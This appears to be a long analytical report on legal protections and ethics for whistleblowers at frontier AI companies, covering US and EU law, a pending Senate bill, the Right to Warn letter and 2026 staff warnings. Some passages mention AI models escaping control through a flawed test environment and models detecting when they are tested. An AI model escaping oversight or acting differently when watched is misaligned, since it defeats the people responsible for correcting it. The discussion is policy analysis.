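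LawAI nevertheless opposes protecting every disclosure about a frontier model, because a company could then obtain a rival's model weights or algorithms by hiring one of the rival's employees, and because some public disclosures would be hazardous.

Confidentiality agreements can deter reports even when courts would refuse to enforce them. In finance, SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against an agreement without showing that it stopped anyone from reporting. After the 2024 controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, lawyers for staff wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. The rule does not cover an employee who wants to tell a safety agency about a dangerous model.

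### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, privacy and network security. Member states had to put it into national law by December 17, 2021. The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true and fell within its scope. If their employer then punishes them, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. They are also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

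Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Directive to breaches of the Act. Before then, someone reporting such a breach was protected only if the matter also fell under another area that the Directive covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, but the proposal did not change the date for Article 87.

European law still mostly requires a protected report to concern a breach, but it defines "breach" more broadly than most American statutes do. An act that defeats the purpose of an EU rule can count even if it is not strictly unlawful. The AI Act also creates more rules that a company could breach, such as the requirement that providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.

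### The engineer's position today

The engineer's protection depends on where she works, what her job is and whom her company sells to.

| Law | Would it protect her report? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably not | She has no reason to think that the test breaks any law |
| California's SB 53 | Perhaps | Escape from control is on the list, but her job must involve such risks, and she must reasonably fear more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
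| New York Labor Law 740 | Probably, if she works there | Danger is enough, and she told her manager first |
| Illinois law | Probably, if she works there | A good-faith belief in the danger is enough |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | Nothing in the case concerns securities |
| Federal contractor laws | Perhaps, if the company has a federal contract | Danger is enough on the wording, but she must choose a permitted recipient |
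| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Probably not | She suspects no violation of law |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Perhaps, if she works in the EU | She needs reasonable grounds to think the test breaches the AI Act, which excludes much testing before release but covers systemic risks from development |

SB 53 was written for people like her, but its $1 billion damage threshold is a serious obstacle. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could do real harm and still fall far below it. She would have to argue that an escaped model might do something much worse, which a company could call speculative.

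Her position would be much stronger if the company's published framework promised an independent check of every test environment and managers had skipped it. The company would then probably have violated SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting the violation. A good lawyer would tell her to look for a broken rule like this, because she would be safer reporting the missed check than the flaw itself, even though the flaw is what could hurt people.

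### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would remove most of this variation. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against them because of a protected report.

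A person could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In each case a reasonable belief is enough, so a person who made an honest mistake would still be protected.

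"Substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and courts have interpreted the phrase for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. The engineer's report meets this test fairly well, because she can point to a specific flaw and a date, and a similar escape has already happened. A warning that AI might eventually destroy humanity would do badly, even if it were sincere. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill not to protect reports of "highly speculative future harms".

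The other phrase, "failure to appropriately respond", is new to federal whistleblower law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues recommend deleting it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), an analysis published by AIWI. They argue that the whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that courts might need years to decide what counts as an appropriate response. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

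The phrase has some merit, because frontier AI companies deal with dangerous capabilities every day, and an official learns little from a report that a danger exists if the company is handling it well. The burden may also be lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase could leave the earliest warnings unprotected. When the engineer first tells her manager about the flaw, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. If the manager fires her immediately, the company could argue that she had reported a danger but no failure to deal with it. Deleting the phrase seems better, because a law that encourages people to speak up early should not leave room for that argument.

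The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to anyone at the company whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act. It does not list the press or watchdog groups. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to list state regulators and attorneys general explicitly and to cover violations of state AI laws. As written, it would not protect an employee merely for reporting a breach of SB 53, although California law might.

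### Proof and compensation

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill also forbids agreements that force the employee into private arbitration first.

The bill takes its burden of proof from an airline safety law. The employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In the engineer's case, an email from her manager complaining about the report might be enough to shift the burden to the company. If the company had already planned to close her team, it could win the case with records of that plan.

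The bill allows years to bring a court case, with an outer limit of ten, but it borrows its procedure from the airline law, which gives employees only 90 days to file the first complaint. That deadline probably applies under the bill too, so an employee who waits to see whether the company relents could lose the claim.

An employee who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. But AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares or similar instruments, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee has not yet earned outright. They cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

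Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year. If back pay covers only cash, doubling it gives her about $557,000, no more than she would have earned by staying silent. She may also have lost later equity grants and any rise in their value. Gitau and colleagues would have the bill cover equity too.

They also point out that many AI staff depend on their employer for a visa, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. They propose giving these workers a temporary right to stay and work while a complaint is pending, and letting a court keep a whistleblower in their job during the case. Both changes seem worthwhile, because an award several years later would not undo a forced move abroad.

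### Rights that a contract cannot remove

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive the rights that the bill creates. Bullock and Arnold regard this as essential because frontier AI companies could otherwise use broad confidentiality agreements to cancel the protection. Gitau and colleagues agree but think the clause would help employees too late, since someone who reads a frightening agreement may never find out that it is unenforceable. They would add a ban modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, so that a company would break the law by imposing such an agreement.

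Trade secrets may be a harder problem. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, and trade-secret law applies even without a contract. If the engineer sends an agency a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law, the 2016 immunity does not clearly cover her, and the company could argue that her disclosure was not lawful. A court might reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

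### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators' staff may learn as much about a model's dangers as the AI company's employees do. They might see the company publish only its favourable results, design a test that understates what a model can do, or release a model despite serious warnings. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. These staff work for the evaluator, which sometimes tests models through an unpaid partnership, so Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill does not protect them against the AI company.

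The bill would seem to protect an evaluator's employee from being fired by the evaluator, because the report does not have to concern the person's own employer. It would not stop the AI company from cutting off the evaluator's access or pressing the evaluator to remove the person. Losing access could be worse than a fine for an organisation whose work is testing other companies' models.

Gitau and colleagues propose to protect any person, including an organisation, that has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence that person's work through a contract. Congress and the courts have broadened whistleblower protection in similar ways before. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because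 the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress changed the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covered contractors' employees. The EU Directive already covers people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

If the engineer described the flaw to an outside evaluator instead of an agency, the bill would not protect her, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients. The proposed changes would not help her either, since they protect evaluators who speak out but not employees who give them information. She would lack protection even though evaluators probably have more of the expertise needed to judge her claim than most government offices do.

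### The bill's progress

The Senate referred the original bill to a committee on May 15, 2025, the day it was introduced. A year later, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed no further action.

Its sponsors, Grassley and Coons, then submitted nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists their amendment among more than 200 and records that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means that it was waiting for possible consideration. The amendment had not been rejected, but submitting it had achieved little.

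By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the full Senate had apparently not passed its own, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version. A compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept the whistleblower provision, and AI employees cannot rely on it unless it becomes law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

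Whistleblower protections could also become law through the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader draft from June that also includes rules on transparency and independent verification. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the stronger proposal for whistleblowers.

### If the authority does not act

Protecting employees from dismissal does not ensure that anyone investigates their reports. LawAI recommended that a federal law create a hotline or give a particular office the job of receiving reports securely. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does neither, and it sets no deadline for a reply. An engineer with a week before the test would have to guess which agency might understand the problem. An agency's own interests may also discourage it from investigating, as when a defence agency depends on a company's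 models and is reluctant to start an inquiry that could delay them.

The EU has gone further. In November 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. Under the Directive, an authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. These deadlines are too slow for a report about a test planned for the following week.

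The Directive therefore protects some public disclosures. A person may go public after reporting to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. A report might have little prospect of success because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority may be colluding with the company.

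Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the American bill, with an exception for classified information. They describe protection for direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in the United States. That is true of most law for private employees, but the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal staff who talk to the press if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release.

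Under the conditions Gitau and colleagues propose, the engineer could warn the public before the test if she reasonably believed an escape was an imminent and serious danger. Under the EU Directive, she would also need reasonable grounds to think the test breached EU law.

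## The case for a right to warn the public

Protected reports to government help only if an authority has the power and the will to act. Some people who have worked at frontier AI companies therefore argue that staff should be free to speak publicly when the company will not act and no authority can. They mostly accept that a concern should go through a confidential process first if an adequate one exists, and they do not claim a right to publish whatever seems worrying.

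### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024. Thirteen people signed it, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including former OpenAI employees Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

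The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to tell governments, and have none to tell civil society. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, hardly anyone except current and former employees could make the companies answer to the public. But confidentiality agreements silence those employees, and ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal conduct. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

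- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that have already vested.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
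- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The promise not to retaliate against staff for disclosing confidential information is the most demanding one for a company. The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. The EU Directive sets out a similar order of steps, but it covers only breaches of law. Under the letter's terms, a company can make most public disclosures unjustified by building a process that works.

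OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The company had just backed away from a policy that threatened the stock grants of departing employees who did not cooperate. The hotline and the committee would not have satisfied the signatories, who wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

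The letter is less clear about trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines trade secrets as information about how systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Confidential information is anything non-public, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An employee could therefore reveal that managers had dismissed a warning without revealing how to train the model.

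But if trade secrets count as confidential information, the promise not to retaliate might protect employees who reveal them, since it has no exception for trade secrets. The letter does not make clear whether an engineer could reveal a training method, after everything else had failed, if the method itself was the danger. It also has no explicit exception for hazardous information, which may not be a trade secret. The rule against unnecessary release would probably keep most hazardous information private, but an explicit exception would be safer.

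### When speaking out is permissible, and when it is a duty

An employee who has promised confidentiality needs a good reason to break the promise. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic 2023) adds that disclosure can be disloyal to colleagues, who may lose their jobs over it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many philosophers assume that employees owe the firm at least some loyalty, while others see employment as an exchange of money for labour that creates no such duty.

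The business ethicist Richard De George developed the standard account of when a disclosure is justified. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives his five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
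3. The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to others and their own safety make reasonable.
4. The employee has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. Disclosure will probably avert the harm, as far as the employee can reasonably tell, and its cost is not excessive.

De George holds that whistleblowing is permissible when it meets the first three conditions and a duty when it meets all five. The duty depends on the chance of success and the risk to the whistleblower because people do not have to make huge sacrifices for others, especially when the sacrifice will probably achieve nothing. Tyler Shultz, who exposed deception at the blood-testing company Theranos, faced a legal fight that cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether such risks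 put whistleblowing beyond the call of duty.

Novakovic presents De George's conditions differently, counting documented evidence among those an employee must meet before whistleblowing is permissible. The difference matters a great deal for AI because the most serious warnings concern events that have not happened.

The philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity rather than on preventing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an employee has this duty if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she publicly reveals what she knows. *Whistleblowing*, published by Oxford University Press, quotes his observation that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal".

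Davis thought the standard account fitted real whistleblowers badly. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The testimony came too late to save the crew, so preventing their deaths cannot have justified it. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the case. Davis's account also applies only to current insiders, so it excludes Edward Snowden and the tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand, even though most people would call them whistleblowers.

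### A researcher who cannot prove the danger

Suppose a researcher who trains models thinks there is a one in ten chance that a future model will escape human control and kill most of humanity within a decade. She bases this on trends in test results and what colleagues tell her. No experiment could prove her right before such a model exists. Her manager and the board share her worry, but they intend to continue because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

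De George's first condition is that the product "will" do serious harm. She believes only that it might, so she fails the condition if it is read literally. But a one-in-ten chance of killing most people is far worse than the certainty of injuring a hundred, so it would be strange if only the smaller harm could justify a warning. If the condition covers grave risks, she meets it, along with the two conditions about internal reporting, and is permitted to speak. If Novakovic is right that permission requires documented evidence, she is not permitted to speak, or at least not about extinction.

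On De George's account, she probably has no duty to speak. Her evidence might not convince an impartial observer, and stopping one company might only help its rival. A warning that led to rules for every company could do more good, but she has little reason to think hers is likely to.

The size of a possible disaster cannot replace evidence altogether. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and an imaginative person could invent a story with those odds about almost any technology. If that were enough to justify breaking a promise, nobody could rely on a promise of secrecy. It seems better to require stronger evidence for more damaging disclosures. An employee who says she is frightened harms few people, so she needs much less evidence than one who publishes a colleague's messages or the details of a security system.

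Davis's account is more demanding. If it is wrong to expose people to the risk of a disaster without their consent, the company is already doing wrong and the researcher's work contributes to it, so she does not need to show that a disaster will happen. She might then have a duty to speak even if nobody would listen. But her managers could answer that a careful company in the lead makes the world safer than a reckless one would, so continuing is the least bad choice. Whether they are right depends partly on the odds, which she cannot prove.

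If she resigns quietly, she stops contributing, and the duty Davis describes seems to lapse. That looks too lenient, since the company may use her training methods for years.

### The court brief and the February resignations

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. Four of them, including Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders, had signed the Right to Warn letter under their own names.

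One of the 12, Todor Markov, added a declaration alleging that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had lied to staff about his knowledge of and involvement in the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI made departing employees sign. Markov also called OpenAI's charter, which promised to put safety ahead of racing, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, but said that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change.

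Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. His declaration is also more specific than most public warnings. It describes what a named person told staff about a particular practice, and other employees could confirm or contradict it.

The resignations of February 2026 were much vaguer. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a letter on February 9. "The world is in peril," he wrote, and not only from AI. PC Gamer mocked the letter as an "epic vaguepost". According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, many commentators suggested that compromises on safety had prompted his exit. A warning this vague leaves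 readers to guess at the accusation, which is unfair to the company and not much use to the public.

### The petition

The largest public warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not demand an immediate pause.

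Unlike the Right to Warn letter, the petition had the support of senior company leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it the same day, arguing that preaching doom and centralising regulation was more dangerous.

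A petition can inform people without revealing any secret, although one that the boss has signed is hardly whistleblowing and takes less courage to join. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed one such petition partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Many researchers may have worried privately without knowing how many of their competitors' staff agreed.

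### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic, published late on September 8, US time, reached far more people. The main post had over 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million the day after that, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). The number of people was probably smaller, since these figures count views.

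Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he did not call the safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure on the companies. He did not want private companies to decide alone whether to develop such systems.

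Two Anthropic employees who were staying at the company supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

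Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace releases. Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low, but he worried about AI systems that help build ever more capable successors.

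These endorsements make it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent, but they are weaker evidence than independent opinions would be, because the three men worked at the same company and may have learned their views from the same colleagues. As The Next Web points out, Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement, and many serious researchers would put it far lower.

Critics also suspect that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful, but that explanation fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

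### Opinions, confidential facts and the demand for proof

Coxon gave an opinion about where the industry is heading, but he did not publish a test record or an email. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist whom Forlini quotes, concluded that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he did not reveal any non-public information about the practices that worried him. Coxon is a borderline case under Near and Miceli's definition, because he accused his employers of an illegitimate practice but described it only in broad terms.

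An opinion like Coxon's may break a non-disparagement agreement, but it reveals nothing that a confidentiality agreement protects, so the case for letting staff express it is strong. Revealing a confidential fact needs more justification, because the company may have a good reason to keep it secret and the employee may have misunderstood it. The Right to Warn signatories drew roughly this line. They asked companies to allow open criticism in general, and to protect confidential disclosures only after other processes had failed.

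Some statements make factual claims about a company's research without revealing anything a competitor could use. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan is one example, and Coxon's comment to Axios that models detecting when people are testing them is "just a daily fact" of the work is another. Outsiders can ask the company whether such claims are true, which they cannot do with a feeling of dread.

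Forlini mainly complains that Coxon offered no proof and no examples that the public or regulators could act on. He named no project to stop, no warning that had been ignored and no new law to pass. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that such generalities would increase public anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had made a similar complaint about the Right to Warn group in 2024. The only specific allegation it found in the accompanying press coverage came from Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied the allegation.

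Platformer also suggested that the signatories said no more because their agreements forbade it. It is unreasonable to demand documents from people a company could sue for supplying them. But this defence works less well for Coxon, who told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared it would cut corners later under pressure. He may have had no damning documents to show. His argument was about the race itself, and much of the evidence for that is already public.

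Given this objection, his warning is a poor basis for punishing any company, but it still gives legislators a reason to question them. Forlini herself thinks the warning has value, partly because a warning without details may make it easier for other researchers to speak. Staff who know of a specific failure can often be precise without publishing secrets. They could name the public promise the company broke and the kind of record that would prove it, and leave it to an authority to demand that record.

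### Who is better placed to judge

An employee who alarms the public can also bypass people who understand the issue better, such as board members and regulators. This is a strong objection to publishing a disputed technical claim, such as that a test environment has a flaw, because an expert with access might settle the dispute in an afternoon, which a frightened public cannot do.

This argument is weaker against the warnings of 2026, because many of the people best placed to judge agreed with them. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Days after the resignation, Amodei called on AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful tools (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*,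 2026). The executives already had the information, but they said that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. A confidential report to the board would not change that.

Experts can estimate the odds of harm, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should bear that risk in exchange for faster progress.

Elected governments have some authority to decide how to respond to warnings about AI, which complicates the right to warn. In September 2026 the Trump administration knew about the warnings and was resisting moves to rein in AI development. A government that has heard a concern and rejected it differs from one that cannot act. Employees may still criticise its decision in public, as any citizen may. But if every rejection counted as a failure of the process, employees could justify releasing confidential information whenever the government disagreed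 with them. To justify a release, they should have further grounds, such as evidence that the company misled the government or that officials never examined the danger.

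## What makes staff take a dispute outside

An employee who disagrees with her company can speak up, keep quiet or find another job. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation that is getting worse "exit", and trying to change it by complaining "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to complain, though some loyal members just wait and hope.

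Exit and voice affect each other. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. But managers also listen more carefully to someone who could leave.

Hirschman pointed out that someone who leaves an organisation that harms everybody still has to live with the harm, unlike a customer who switches to a better brand of toaster. He thought this was one reason people stay too long in governments whose policies they oppose, hoping to limit the damage from inside. He complained that American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War almost never resigned in protest. Similarly, resigning doesn't protect a researcher who thinks her company's models endanger everyone, so she may stay and argue, or leave and go public, as Coxon did.

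Hirschman's "voice" covers everything from a word with the manager to a press campaign. Putting numbers on the choice helps explain why someone would pick one over the other.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company finds that managers have skipped a safety test they promised to run. To use invented numbers, fixing the problem is worth 100 to her and staying silent is worth 0. Reporting it inside the company has a 40% chance of getting it fixed, and she counts the time and awkwardness as a loss of 10. Going public has a 50% chance of getting it fixed, but she counts the harm to herself as a loss of 60, mostly because she could lose her job.

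| Situation | Report inside | Go public | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 − 10 = 30 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Report inside |
| The chance of success inside falls to 5% | 5 − 10 = −5 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Stay silent |
| The cost of going public then falls to 30 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 0 | Go public |

When managers stop listening, an employee stops raising concerns with them. She goes public only when she also has less to lose by doing so. A company that ignores its staff may therefore hear nothing for years and then face a disclosure after an unrelated change, such as a job offer from a rival.

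The factors usually used to explain disclosure each change a number in the table. Fixing a more severe problem is worth more. Stronger evidence improves her chances whichever route she takes, and a failed internal attempt lowers her estimate of the chance of success inside the company. Expected retaliation increases what she stands to lose, while weak penalties or another job to go to reduce it. If many colleagues have access to the same information, the company will find it harder to identify her. A reporter who understands the subject and protects sources makes going public both safer and more likely to work.

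The severity of a problem matters less than one might expect while the company is still listening. At the start, going public improves her chance of success by only 10 percentage points and costs her 50 more than raising the problem internally, so she would bypass the company only if fixing the problem were worth more than 500. Once the chance of success inside the company has fallen to 5%, she would go public over any problem worth more than 120 to fix, even at the original cost of 60.

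She can also report inside first and go public only if that fails. If going public has a downside of 30 and the company still has a 40% chance of fixing the problem, this is worth 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 42, compared with 20 for going public immediately. If the company's chance is only 5%, it is worth −5 + 0.95 × 20 = 14, so she should go public immediately. These figures assume that the internal report doesn't make going public later more dangerous, but it may, because the company would then know whom to suspect.

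Few people make calculations like this before calling a reporter, and many would also feel guilty about staying silent. But the example shows that the effect of each condition depends on the others, which makes it hard to study any one separately.

### What people say and what they do

Most research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do, because it is hard to find employees who have seen wrongdoing and will talk about it. One systematic review, *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, included 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions and sorted the factors in them into 119 detailed themes. *The Role of Personality in Whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites evidence that people report more often when the wrongdoing is severe, when they stand to gain money by reporting, and when the organisation approves of reporting.

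People's stated intentions to report wrongdoing may be a poor guide to whether they do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly correlated with the intention to report than with actual reporting. According to *On the Appropriateness of Research Design*, by Bjørkelo and Bye, the meta-analysis found only two studies that directly compared intentions with actions, and these suggested that the two were unrelated. Bjørkelo and Bye checked 40 later studies that cited the meta-analysis and found none that made the comparison.

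In the meta-analysis, the threat of retaliation reduced people's stated willingness to report but had no relation to whether they actually did. In one of the studies behind this result, published by Miceli and Near in 1984, US government employees said how confident they were that they would not suffer retaliation for reporting. Those who had reported to someone outside, usually as well as inside, saw the greatest risk, followed by those who had seen wrongdoing but stayed silent, and then those who had reported only inside.

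This doesn't show that retaliation fails to deter people, because the researchers asked about the risk after the employees had acted. Those who went outside may have learned about retaliation by suffering it. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no study that had measured what employees expected and then tracked who reported. Retaliation for an internal report may also push people outside, because someone who has already lost a promotion or a job has less to lose by going public.

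*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared real and imagined decisions about reporting in a single survey of 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Oelrich asked these employees whether they had reported it and asked the others to imagine such a case.

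In real decisions, each extra point of fear of retaliation, on a five-point scale, went with a fall of about 8 percentage points in the chance of reporting (a coefficient of −0.32, where Oelrich scored a report as 5 and silence as 1). The coefficient for imagined decisions was only −0.08, so people seem to underestimate how much fear will affect them. But the regression included only 215 real decisions, and the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared when Oelrich used a different statistical method and kept only the most definite answers to the imagined case. Fear was linked to silence in real decisions under both methods.

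Oelrich's measure of fear also included the worry that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly. It therefore combines fear of being harmed for reporting with doubt that reporting will work, and the two may call for different remedies. Protection from dismissal would help someone who is afraid but do little for someone who thinks reporting is pointless.

Willingness to report also depends on relationships at work. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to, by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.46), and more willing to report someone near their own level than someone further away in the hierarchy (d = 0.34). Both results suggest that staff at a frontier AI company would tend to stay silent, because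 the person responsible for a risky decision may be a friend on the same small team or a chief executive several levels up. Again, the experiments measured only intentions.

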